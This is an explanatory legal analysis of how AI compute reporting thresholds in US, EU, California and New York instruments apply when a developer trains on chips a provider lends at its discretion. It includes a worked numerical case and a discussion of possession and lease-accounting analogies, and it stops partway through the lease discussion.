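# Who Must Count Compute They Can Use Only at a Provider's Discretion? Attribution Under AI Reporting Thresholds

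## Compute reporting thresholds and how developers obtain compute

A compute reporting threshold is an amount of computation above which the law requires someone to report an AI project to a government. "Compute" means computing power, including both the hardware and the work it does. The best-known threshold is 10^26 arithmetic operations for training a single model. When the US Department of Commerce proposed a regulation with that threshold and another for computing clusters, it estimated in the Federal Register (2024) that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds.

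Such a rule is simple to apply to a company that trains its own model on its own machines. But many developers (the people or organisations that train a model or have one trained) own few machines or none. They use the hardware of a compute provider, the company that owns or operates it. Their terms range from a long lease to discretionary access, under which the provider may grant, reduce or refuse access as it likes and the developer has no right to complain. The operations run under discretionary access still have to be counted in somebody's total, and a rule of attribution decides whose. No AI law appears to settle attribution for this kind of access, so much of the reasoning has to rely on analogies from other fields.

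### Why lawmakers count compute

Nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists, and by then its developer may be about to release it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) points out that a developer can, however, estimate training compute before training starts and calculate it with little effort afterwards. Researchers have also found that models make fewer errors as their training compute grows, a pattern described by scaling laws. Fewer errors tend to go with wider abilities, and wider abilities with greater possible harm. Because compute costs money, a high threshold exempts small companies and university groups. A compute provider can also confirm how much compute a customer used without learning the customer's methods.

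Training compute is still a rough measure of danger, as its defenders admit. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, cites research finding that improvements in language-model algorithms are equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months. Models that stay under a fixed threshold can therefore be more capable each year. Training compute has also grown about fourfold a year, by Heim and Koessler's figures. At that pace, a developer whose largest run is a tenth of the threshold will pass it in about twenty months. In a 2024 paper that Heim and Koessler set out to answer, Sara Hooker doubted that compute tracks risk well and warned that thresholds could soon be obsolete.

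They answer that compute should serve only as a first filter to pick out the models a regulator ought to look at, and that closer tests should then determine what the developer must do about them. That seems a good answer for a reporting duty, where the developer of a harmless model picked out by the filter only has to do some paperwork, but it would be a much weaker one for a ban.

Heim and Koessler regard compute as a hard measure to evade, because a developer who cuts compute to stay under the threshold will generally end up with a weaker model. This argument doesn't help when the developer uses just as much compute and the dispute is over who must count it.

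### A total and a speed

Lawmakers have used two quantities with easily confused names. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. FLOP/s is the number of operations that hardware can perform each second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled. In that analogy, FLOP/s is the car's speed.

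Speed and time together give the total:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of their theoretical peak speed that chips achieve in practice. Chips fall short of the peak because they wait for data, for each other and for repairs. Heim and Koessler give the example of one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip with a peak of 312 TFLOP/s (312 trillion operations a second). Running at that rate for a week, it would perform 1.9 × 10^20 operations.

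A training-run threshold applies to the total computation used to train a model. A cluster threshold applies to the peak speed of connected hardware that someone holds, regardless of what the machines are doing or whether they are switched on. The usual figures are 10^26 FLOP for the run and 10^20 FLOP/s for the cluster. A cluster at that threshold would reach the training threshold in a million seconds, or about 11.5 days, if it ran at its theoretical peak. At 34% utilisation it would need 34 days. A smaller cluster would take longer, but a developer willing to wait could use it to train a very large model without ever triggering the cluster threshold.

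The two triggers also give a government different information. A report on a training run describes a particular model and its hazards, while a report on a cluster shows who could build such a model and where. The Commerce Department had a reason to want both, since it relied on the Defense Production Act, a statute about industrial readiness. It wrote in the Federal Register that the government needed to know how many companies were developing advanced models, how many planned to, and how many had the necessary hardware. The terms on which a developer got its chips hardly matter for counting the companies that are developing models, but they matter a great deal for counting those that have the hardware.

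### The instruments and their status

Compute thresholds entered American law with President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. It directed the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health. The department also had to collect reports from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent out a mandatory survey in January 2024 and proposed a standing rule that September.

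Under the proposal, a US person or company would notify the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) each quarter of any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those planned for the next six months. BIS would then send questions about security and test results, which the company would have 30 days to answer. After a notification, the company would file for seven more quarters, even if only to confirm that it had nothing new to report. BIS's press release for the rule, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), described the rule's audience as leading AI developers and cloud providers. The draft rule instead attaches the duty to conducting a training run or to acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster, so a cloud company would report because of its hardware.

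President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) does not mention the BIS proposal, but it instructs two White House officials to review agency actions taken under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend them as appropriate. The proposal had not become law by 20 July 2026. It would have added a section 702.7 to the federal regulations on industrial surveys, but on that date eCFR's *Title 15*, the government's continuously updated edition of those regulations, ended that part at section 702.6. The draft is not binding, but it is useful as a detailed text that sets out both triggers together.

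The European Union's AI Act, which is in force, sets a lower threshold. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has the capabilities of the most advanced models and so poses systemic risk. The Act uses "provider" to mean the entity that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, not the company that supplies the compute. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite passing it. The Act's duties for such models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had power to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

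In the United States, the states have acted ahead of Congress. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois' SB 315 addresses similar matters. A developer that passes California's threshold of 10^26 operations becomes a "frontier developer", which must publish certain documents and report serious safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue have heavier duties. Passing the threshold does not in itself require a developer to send a notice.

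The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026, uses the same threshold. It would cover only developers who train models above 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments among the bill's requirements. The bill sorts developers into tiers by revenue and spending, and the largest companies have all the duties of the smaller ones plus some of their own, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill went to two House committees the day it was introduced. In November, Trahan published a plan to rewrite the bill so that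 it would not override stricter state laws, Broadband Breakfast reported. If Congress does not pass the bill before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

| Instrument | Trigger | Person bound | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US, 2023) | Training run above 10^26 operations (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data); cluster above 10^20 operations per second | Companies developing, or intending to develop, dual-use foundation models; anyone who acquires, develops or possesses such a cluster | No longer in force; President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 |
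| BIS proposed rule (US, 2024) | Training run above 10^26 operations; cluster above 10^20 operations per second, with network links above 300 Gbit/s | US citizens, residents and entities that do, or within six months plan to do, either thing | A proposal only; absent from the federal regulations on 20 July 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP of training | The "provider", roughly the developer that puts the model on the EU market | In force; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
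| California SB 53 | Training above 10^26 operations | Frontier developers, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Training above 10^26 operations | Frontier developers, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (US) | Training above 10^26 operations | Developers, in tiers by revenue and spending | A bill in House committees; its sponsors are rewriting it |

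The cluster threshold appears only in the first two rows, and neither of those is law today. So for now, a developer using borrowed hardware has to worry about its total training compute. A cluster threshold could return, and legislators would probably start from the BIS wording.

Some measures use compute for purposes other than reporting. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required a licence to export the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of any closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026).

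### How developers obtain compute

Owning the hardware gives a developer the most security. The owner decides what runs and for how long, and only a creditor or a court can take the machines away. Leasing a dedicated site is nearly as secure. Another company owns the building, and perhaps the chips, but only the developer's jobs run there and the lease fixes the term. With reserved capacity, the developer shares a data centre with other customers and contracts for a set number of chips over a set period. Leases and reservations both provide firm access, meaning that the user has a contractual right to the capacity.

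With on-demand access, which is looser, the customer asks for machines when it wants them, pays by the hour or the second, and gets them if any are free. It can usually keep the machines it has for as long as it pays, but it has no assurance that its next request will succeed. Spot instances provide interruptible access. They are spare machines, rented at a discount, that the compute provider may take back at short notice when it has a better use for them. A developer can still train a sizeable model this way by regularly saving a copy of the partly trained model and resuming from the last copy after each interruption.

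In a managed training service, the customer sends data and settings through an API (an interface by which one program makes requests of another), and the compute provider schedules and runs the job on its own hardware. The customer may not know how many chips were used. With an inference API, the customer has even less control, and only sends prompts to a finished model and receives its output. Those chips are not training a model for the customer, although the customer may later train one on the output. Both services are low in the order because the customer has so little control over the hardware. The order is not a strict ranking by security of supply, since the supply can be reliable and a large customer may well have a guaranteed volume.

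The last type of contract covers whatever compute the owner chooses to release, with no promised amount. A parent company might let a subsidiary use the chips that its own products leave idle, or an investor with a data centre might do the same for a start-up. The developer may have every reason to expect a generous supply, but it has no entitlement, meaning a right it could enforce if the supply stopped. While it has the chips, however, it can use them just as their owner would, and the lack of an entitlement does not make the resulting model any less capable.

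### The worked case

Suppose a compute provider owns 200,000 H100-class chips connected by one fast network. Each chip has a peak speed of 989 TFLOP/s for 16-bit arithmetic without sparsity, a hardware shortcut that skips zeros and doubles the rated speed. The BIS proposal also excludes this shortcut. A developer may use only the chips that the provider releases at its sole discretion. The provider releases 40,000 chips for 90 days, and the developer uses them for the whole period on a single training run, at 34% utilisation.

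| | Whole cluster | Developer's share |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 200,000 | 40,000 |
| Peak speed | 2.0 × 10^20 FLOP/s | 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP/s |
| Operations per day at 34% utilisation | 5.8 × 10^24 | 1.16 × 10^24 |
| Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | 17 days | 86 days |
| Total after 90 days | 5.2 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP |

The developer's run passes the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP on the ninth day and 10^26 FLOP after about 86 days, four days before it ends. The developer's share of the hardware stays well below the cluster threshold, which takes about 101,000 chips to reach at this chip speed. Even in 8-bit arithmetic, where the same chips have about twice the peak speed, the share would come to only 7.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s, still below the threshold. The compute provider is above the cluster threshold whether or not it lends out any chips.

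The developer is therefore over one threshold and under the other if its capacity is counted as the 40,000 chips it currently has. That count is debatable. If only compute the developer can demand counts, its capacity is zero, because it can't demand any. Including everything the owner might choose to release would raise the figure to the full 2.0 × 10^20 FLOP/s and put the developer over both thresholds.

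The training total exceeds 10^26 by a thin margin, and much of that margin depends on the owner. If the owner had released 38,000 chips instead of 40,000, the run would have ended just short of 10^26. Taking the chips back on day 80 would also have kept it below that figure. The developer has some influence too, since utilisation below 32.5% would have had the same effect, but no developer wants to waste chips.

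This makes advance notice awkward. The BIS proposal covered runs that a company planned within six months, and the EU duty can begin as soon as it becomes known that a model will pass the threshold. On the first day, the developer knows how large a model it wants to train but not whether it will still have the chips on day 86. The compute provider is more likely to know how long the chips will be available, but it may not know what the developer is using them for.

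## Compute used in a training run

After a training run ends, a developer using borrowed chips can calculate how many operations the run used. A training-run threshold depends on that total, regardless of who owns the chips. The American and European texts agree on this but differ on who must act on the result.

### The words of the triggers

The BIS proposal in the Federal Register has the plainest wording. Its first trigger is "conducting any AI model training run using more than 10^26 computational operations". The proposal defines a training run as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, including pre-training (the long first stage, on a large body of data) and later fine-tuning. It does not define "conducting".

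In the next clause, the trigger for clusters is "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" one. The drafters used the language of property for clusters but not for training runs, and a lawyer would normally read that difference as deliberate.

The presumption in Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act applies to a model when the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. The article doesn't mention any person, and the model's total would be the same whether the chips belonged to the developer or to five different cloud companies. The quotation comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission reads the Act. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission will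 base its enforcement on them.

The governor of California approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025. In the text Counsel Stack reproduces, the bill defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". The person must also have used, or intend to use, computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations on the model. New York's amended RAISE Act repeats this definition word for word except for a cross-reference, as shown in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026).

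On an ordinary reading, a person can "use" computing power without owning it or having any right to it. Someone who drives a friend's car has used it, even if the friend could have asked for it back at any time.

The BIS draft's threshold applies to a single training run, while those of the EU and the two states apply to a model's total compute. Suppose the owner in the worked case took its 40,000 chips back on day 60 and released them again a month later, for another 30 days. The first stretch would come to 7.0 × 10^25 FLOP and the second to 3.5 × 10^25, which pass 10^26 only when added together. The developer would have to add them under the EU's cumulative total, but under the BIS draft only if they formed a single run. They probably would, since training would resume where it had stopped, but the draft has no rule on interruptions.

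### The EU's provider

Article 51 applies to models, and a model's provider is responsible for it. Article 3(3) defines the provider as whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for the model. Releasing a model through an API or a cloud service counts as placing it on the market. The European Commission also includes some models that a company keeps to itself, such as one it uses internally for work essential to a service it provides to others.

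The guidelines illustrate the definition with imaginary companies. Company A is the provider of a model it places on the market, whether A develops the model itself or company B develops it on A's behalf. Uploading the model to a repository that company C hosts doesn't make C the provider. For a consortium's model, the provider is usually the coordinator but may be the consortium itself, depending on the facts.

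None of these examples involves a company that only supplies chips, but the one about B comes close. B develops the model, perhaps on its own hardware, but A is still the provider. If training the model doesn't make B the provider, lending B the chips presumably wouldn't make another company the provider either.

A hardware owner can still be a model's provider for other reasons. Suppose the compute provider in the worked case is the developer's parent company, has the developer train a model, and then releases that model in the EU under its own name. The parent is the model's provider, and would be even if it had rented all the chips from an unrelated company.

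The European Commission can treat a company as a model's provider even if the company took no part in the training. This happens when the original developer has clearly excluded the EU from the places where others can distribute or use the model, but the company builds the model into a system and sells that system in the EU anyway. If the original training used more than 10^25 FLOP, the company is then the provider of a model that the Act presumes to pose systemic risk.

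### Estimating the total

An annex to the guidelines explains how to estimate training compute. Its hardware method is the usual multiplication, with a letter for each term:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the seconds of use, H the peak speed of each chip and U the average utilisation. If the chips are of several types, H is their average peak speed, weighted by the number of chips of each type. All operations count equally whatever their numerical precision, so a developer cannot count 8-bit operations at a reduced rate.

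The formula doesn't depend on who owns the hardware or on what terms the developer uses it. In one of the European Commission's examples, an unnamed language model was trained for 370,000 chip-hours on H100s, according to its published description. Using a peak of 989 TFLOP/s and 50% utilisation, the Commission calculates 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP without needing to know who owned the chips.

If the owner changes the number of chips available during a run, the developer applies the formula to each period in which the number is constant and adds up the results. Suppose the owner in the worked case had released 60,000 chips for the first 30 days and 30,000 for the next 60. Each period would have contributed 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, for a total of 1.05 × 10^26, the same as with 40,000 chips for 90 days.

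Some developers won't know how many chips they used. They can estimate from the design of the model instead. For many large language models in which every parameter takes part in processing every piece of text, the guidelines give this approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data, counting repeats. For a model with 500 billion parameters and 35 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP, the same total as in the worked case. A developer that chose the model's size and training data knows both numbers, so it can't claim not to know the total just because the compute provider keeps its records private.

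Some of the compute that an owner releases may not count toward the total. The European Commission lets developers exclude purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations, and exploratory research that improves the model only through what people learn from it. Fine-tuning and generating private synthetic data do count. If the developer in the worked case had spent ten of its 90 days on evaluations and exploratory research, its total under these rules would have been 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP, although the owner would have released the same number of chips.

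With either method, the estimate must be accurate, in the developer's best judgement, to within 30% of the reported figure, and the developer must document its assumptions. For a reported total of 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP, that allows a true figure between 7.3 × 10^25 and 1.36 × 10^26. The lower end is still more than seven times the EU threshold, but the true figure could be above or below a threshold of 10^26. The definitions in California and New York include no error margin and no method of estimation, so a developer there whose best estimate is 1.05 × 10^26 cannot use the Commission's 30% margin to declare itself under the threshold.

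### New York's price test

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version of the RAISE Act that the legislature first passed, defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train and had a compute cost above $100 million. It imposed duties on large developers, meaning those that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent over $100 million in total on compute for training such models.

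A cost test could have treated owners and renters differently, because an owner buys its chips once and uses them for years, while a renter pays by the hour. The bill avoided this by valuing compute at the "average published market prices of cloud compute in the United States" at the start of training, so a company with its own data centre would have had to use the same prices as a cloud customer. The bill as introduced, also on the New York State Senate's website, priced all the compute used in training a model, but the version that passed priced only the final training run.

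The training run in the worked case uses 40,000 chips for 90 days, or 86.4 million chip-hours. That much compute would cost more than $100 million at any average price above about $1.16 per chip-hour, whatever the developer actually paid.

It is less certain that compute counted if the developer paid nothing for it. The bill defined compute cost as a cost "incurred to pay for compute", and a large developer had to have "spent" the money. A subsidiary whose parent lent it idle chips could have argued that it incurred no cost and spent nothing. But a company that owned its chips would not have paid a cloud provider either, and the bill was plainly meant to put a market price on that company's compute. The subsidiary's argument looks weak, though a court might have had to settle it.

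The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, removed the price test when it repealed and replaced the original article. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the amendment dropped both the dollar threshold and a separate rule for distilled models, which are smaller models trained with the help of a larger one. The definitions now in New York's code don't mention compute cost. The count of operations remains, and it applies equally to owned and rented chips without anyone having to price them.

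### The worked case after day 86

Once the run in the worked case passes 10^26 FLOP, the developer has used the amount of computing power that California and New York specify. The owner could have taken the chips back before then, but that doesn't reduce the total.

The developer chose to continue the run. The owner's discretion allowed it to stop the run but did not oblige the developer to keep going. A developer that wanted to stay under 10^26 could have saved its model on day 85 and handed the chips back. The developer might still call it unfair to count this compute, since it had no right to the chips and crossed the threshold only because the owner left them in place. It has a better argument about duties that depend on plans or intentions, because those require it to predict what the owner will do.

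In the EU, the run passes the threshold on the ninth day. A developer that intends to place the model on the EU market would have to notify the Commission by about day 23 at the latest, so a withdrawal on day 80 would come too late to affect that duty. Under the BIS draft, a run that began on 1 January would have crossed 10^26 in late March, and the developer would have had to notify BIS by 15 April.

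BIS would then have sent questions. Under the draft in the Federal Register, these must cover the physical and cybersecurity protections around the training process, among other subjects. A developer using someone else's chips would have needed the compute provider's help to answer, because the provider controls the building and much of the security. A contract that leaves access entirely to the provider's discretion may not oblige the provider to help.

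### Who conducts a run that someone else launches

Suppose the developer never logs in to the cluster. It writes the training code, chooses the data and the size of the model, and sends everything to the compute provider. The provider's engineers start the run, monitor it and restart it when a chip fails. The total is still 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP. Under the BIS draft, the duty to notify would fall on whoever is "conducting" the run. In ordinary usage, that could mean carrying out the run, which the engineers do here, or directing it, which the developer does.

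The rest of the draft supports attributing the training run to the developer. BIS's explanation in the Federal Register describes the covered activities as developing, or intending to develop, a model or cluster above the thresholds. BIS also planned to ask who owns and possesses the model's weights and what red-team tests (structured attempts to find a model's flaws) had found. Engineers who only kept the training job running might know little about either.

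Treating whoever launches the job as the one conducting the run would also cause practical problems. A developer could avoid its reporting duty by asking a data centre technician to launch the job. And if a scheduling program started the job automatically, it would be hard to say that anyone had conducted the run.

Counting the engineers who carry out a run would cover some runs that nobody would otherwise have to report. The draft covers only US persons, including any individual located in the United States. Suppose a foreign company with no one in the United States directs a run on an American compute provider's chips. The provider would have to report that run only if carrying it out counts as well as directing it. A government that wants to know what foreigners train on American hardware would prefer this broader reading, but one undefined verb is weak support for it. The draft also doesn't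 limit the duty to one person per run, so BIS might have expected both companies to report when both were American.

The state laws raise a similar difficulty, because engineers who start a training job have literally "initiated the training". But a frontier developer must also have used the computing power to train the model, and a company that sells computing power to a customer is more naturally described as supplying that power than using it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reads the New York law as excluding companies that only host or deploy models developed by others. That reading doesn't quite cover engineers who help train a model, but it suggests that supplying a service to a developer isn't enough to make a company a frontier developer.

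New York's definition of "person" includes a "group of persons acting in concert", so the state might treat the two companies as a single frontier developer if they designed and trained the model together. Launching a training job on the other company's instructions seems well short of such joint work.

The answers change if the compute provider does more than follow instructions. The last row of the table covers an arrangement in which the provider's engineers choose the design and the data, and the customer specifies only what the finished model should be able to do. The entries for the American texts are inferences from their wording.

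| Arrangement | Who conducts the run (BIS draft) | Frontier developer (California, New York) | Provider (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer launches its own job on borrowed chips | Developer | Developer | Developer, if it places the model on the EU market |
| Compute provider's engineers launch the job on the developer's instructions | Probably the developer | Probably the developer | Developer, if it places the model on the EU market |
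| Compute provider designs and trains the model; customer releases it in the EU under its own name | Compute provider | Compute provider; perhaps also the customer, if ordering the model "initiated" its training | Customer |

In the last arrangement, the EU would deal with the company that releases the model, while BIS would have dealt with the company that trained it. Legislators who revive the BIS wording could also cover the customer by applying it to anyone who conducts a training run or has someone else conduct one for them.

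## Possession and control of a cluster

The cluster trigger in the BIS proposal applies to anyone "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 FLOP/s and a network faster than 300 Gbit/s. It doesn't depend on use, so a developer that trains a model on someone else's chips doesn't meet it merely by using them. The draft in the Federal Register doesn't define "acquiring", "developing" or "possession".

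### Acquiring, developing and possessing

"Acquiring" plainly covers a company that buys the chips, and "developing" covers one that builds the cluster. "Developing" might also cover an AI company that designs a site and has another company build and own it. Neither verb fits an AI company that logs in to a cluster someone else has already built. "Coming into possession" has to cover the remaining ways to obtain a cluster, such as a merger, a lease or perhaps a loan.

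Possession probably doesn't require ownership, so a company could possess a cluster that belongs to someone else. BIS planned to question companies about the "ownership and possession" of model weights, among other things, and the drafters probably wouldn't have used both words if they meant the same thing. The draft doesn't indicate how much power over the machines a company would need to possess them.

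The wording also differs from that of the order behind it, Executive Order 14110. The order covered those who "acquire, develop, or possess" a cluster (Federal Register, 2023). Coming into possession happens on a particular day, whereas possession continues, so a company that already held a cluster when the rule took effect could have argued that it had nothing to report. BIS can't have wanted that result, since it wrote in its explanation of the draft that it expected quarterly reports from companies that "have developed" large clusters. But the wording is awkward for discretionary access, where each release of chips might count as coming into possession again.

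BIS also changed the definition of a cluster. The order's interim definition covered only machines in a single data centre, on a network faster than 100 Gbit/s. The draft raised the minimum network speed and dropped the single-data-centre requirement, so one cluster could span two buildings some miles apart. Under both texts the machines must be "transitively connected", meaning that a chain of fast links joins any two of them, even if no direct link does.

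In the worked case, all 200,000 chips are on one fast network and form one cluster. The developer has 40,000 of them, but that doesn't mean it possesses the cluster, just as renting a flat doesn't mean possessing the whole building. The 40,000 chips could count as a smaller cluster, but their peak of 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP/s is below the reporting threshold. No ordinary meaning of possession covers the 160,000 chips that the owner hasn't released. The developer would therefore have no cluster to report, however broadly a court read "possession".

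The meaning of possession matters once the owner releases more chips. If the owner released 120,000 chips, the developer's share would have a peak of 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, and the developer would have to report if it possessed those chips.

### Custody, exclusive possession and remote use

On the narrowest reading, a company possesses a cluster if it has physical custody of the machines. The owner in the worked case has custody because it runs its own data centre, but a developer that only logs in remotely never could. Many data centres, however, rent space, power and cooling to customers who bring their own chips. On this reading, the landlord would possess its tenants' clusters, although it couldn't train anything on them and might not know how many chips they contain.

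BIS said it wanted information from companies that "have the computing hardware necessary to develop" dual-use models. A landlord who keeps other people's chips in locked rooms doesn't have the hardware in that sense. Reading "possession" as custody also works badly for a cluster that spans several buildings. Suppose a company owns 200,000 chips and keeps half of them in each of two rented buildings, joined by a fast link. Each building's chips have a peak of 9.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s, just below the threshold, so neither landlord has custody of a reportable cluster. The owner would still have to report the cluster when it acquired the chips, but nobody would have to report it on the basis of possession.

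A second possible meaning comes from property law, where a tenant has exclusive possession. During the lease, the tenant can keep other people out of the flat, including the landlord for most purposes. A hotel guest can't, because the hotel keeps a key and may move the guest to another room. A developer that leases a whole dedicated site is like the tenant, and has the hardware in the sense BIS seems to have meant. The developer in the worked case is more like the guest, because it shares a network with the owner, which operates the machines and can take back as many as it likes.

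The broadest reading treats remote use as possession, so that a company possesses a cluster if it can run its own jobs there. One remark in the BIS proposal is weak evidence for this reading. The Bureau wrote that small companies would escape the rule because exceeding the thresholds "requires access to vast computing power", which a developer with 120,000 borrowed chips has. But the remark covers the thresholds for models and clusters together, and training a large model obviously requires access to a lot of compute, so the remark may not bear on what possessing a cluster means.

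The executive order provides better evidence, and most of it weighs against counting remote use. The order required reports to include the location of each cluster and "the amount of total computing power available". A remote customer may know only the region where its machines are, and it has no reason to know how large the rest of the cluster is. The company that owns the cluster knows both facts, and a company that leases the whole site usually does too. BIS repeated this requirement in its explanation, although the draft's list of question topics covers models but not the location or power of clusters. The list was not exhaustive, so BIS could still have asked about them.

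Separate provisions of the order require American cloud companies to report when a foreign person "transacts with" them to train a large model. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, these provisions covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second. The drafters therefore had in mind a customer training on a cluster at the threshold, and they described that customer as a party to a transaction, not as a possessor of the cluster.

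This comparison isn't conclusive. The provisions on foreign customers concern malicious hackers and rely on a law about national emergencies, while the cluster duty relies on the Defense Production Act. The provisions also call some cloud customers a "lessee or sub-lessee", even those with only a reseller account. A contract that calls the customer a lessee therefore wouldn't show that the customer has exclusive possession of any machine.

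| Arrangement | Physical custody | Exclusive possession | Remote use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A landlord houses a cluster that its tenant owns and runs | Landlord | Tenant | Tenant |
| A developer leases a whole site, which the chips' owner guards and maintains | Owner | Developer | Developer |
| A developer has discretionary access to 120,000 of the owner's 200,000 chips | Owner | Owner | Developer, for its share; owner, for the rest |

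The table shows who would possess the cluster on each reading. Exclusive possession seems to suit the draft best. It covers a developer with firm control of a whole site, whom a custody reading would leave out, and it puts the reporting duty on someone who can state the cluster's location and size. BIS also seems to have expected cloud companies to make many of the reports. To assess the rule's effect on small businesses, it chose computing infrastructure, data processing and web hosting as the most suitable industry category. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* likewise describes the rule as one for AI developers and hardware providers.

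### The comments BIS received

The industry groups that commented on the draft mostly complained about its timetable. CCIA, a trade association for computer and internet companies, asked for reports once or twice a year instead of every quarter. It also found the draft unclear about clusters that a company had already reported and was still running. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (*CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final*, 2024) asked whether a company had to keep reporting such clusters, and SIIA (2024), which represents software and information companies, asked the same about clusters in continuous use.

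That uncertainty comes partly from the difference between possessing a cluster and coming into possession of one. But none of the three groups asked who possesses a cluster that one company owns and another uses. The Chamber may have thought the answer obvious. It listed the teams "forecasting future customer compute needs" among the staff who would have to help prepare reports. Such teams work for companies that sell compute, so the Chamber evidently expected compute providers to report.

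Other readers of the draft also did not address the question. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, which summarizes the comment from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, lists four recommendations. They cover voluntary reports by staff and outsiders, reports between the quarterly dates, reporting standards, and information sharing among agencies. The law firm Steptoe repeated the wording of the cluster trigger in a note to clients without explaining what possession required.

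The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, came closest to addressing possession. In its *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024), it observed that the chips used to train advanced systems are "often not owned or directly controlled" by the companies doing the training. It wanted developers to report the hardware they used for a covered training run, and data centres to report the type, number and total computing power of their chips. It also proposed a registry of large clusters that would list individual chips, but it did not ask BIS to define possession.

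With both kinds of report, a government could match the training run to the cluster without deciding who possessed the cluster. This would work well for a rule meant only to collect information about hardware. But if a duty applied to companies whose total capacity passed a threshold, the government would still have to decide whose total included the borrowed chips.

The Future of Life Institute also suggested that the cluster threshold might be too high. It thought 10^19 FLOP/s might be better, because a cluster of that size could reach 10^26 operations in roughly a quarter of a year. About 10,100 H100-class chips would pass this lower threshold. The developer's 40,000 chips in the worked case would be about four times that number, so whether the developer had to report would depend on what "possession" meant.

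### Control under the lease standard

Accountants often have to decide who controls equipment that one company owns and another uses. IFRS 16, the international accounting standard for leases, generally requires a company to show leased assets on its balance sheet, along with the debt for future payments. A company that only buys a service doesn't have to do this, so the standard has to distinguish leasing a computer from buying computing as a service.

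BDO's *Topic 207* defines a lease as a contract that gives a customer control over the use of an identified asset for a set period in exchange for something of value. Throughout that period, the customer must have the right to direct the asset's use and to receive substantially all the economic benefits of using it. An asset does not count as identified if the supplier has a substantive right throughout the period to substitute another one. That right is substantive if the supplier could exercise it in practice and would gain economically by doing so.

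The IFRS Foundation's *IFRS 16 Leases Illustrative Examples* apply these tests to imaginary contracts, two of which involve servers. In one, a technology company supplies a particular server for three years and can replace it only if it breaks down. The customer decides what data to store on the server and which parts of its business the server supports, so it has a lease. In the other, a telecommunications company installs servers at the customer's premises to provide a network service of an agreed quality. The telecommunications company decides how the servers carry the data and may reconfigure or replace them. It therefore controls the servers even though they are in the customer's building, and the customer is only buying a service.

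The choice between dedicated machines and ordinary cloud capacity is similar to the choice between two example contracts for an undersea cable. A customer that contracts for three particular fibres between Hong Kong and Tokyo, and decides what data to send and when, has a lease of those fibres. If it contracts only for the same amount of capacity, equal to three of the cable's 15 fibres, and the supplier decides which fibres carry its traffic, it has no lease.

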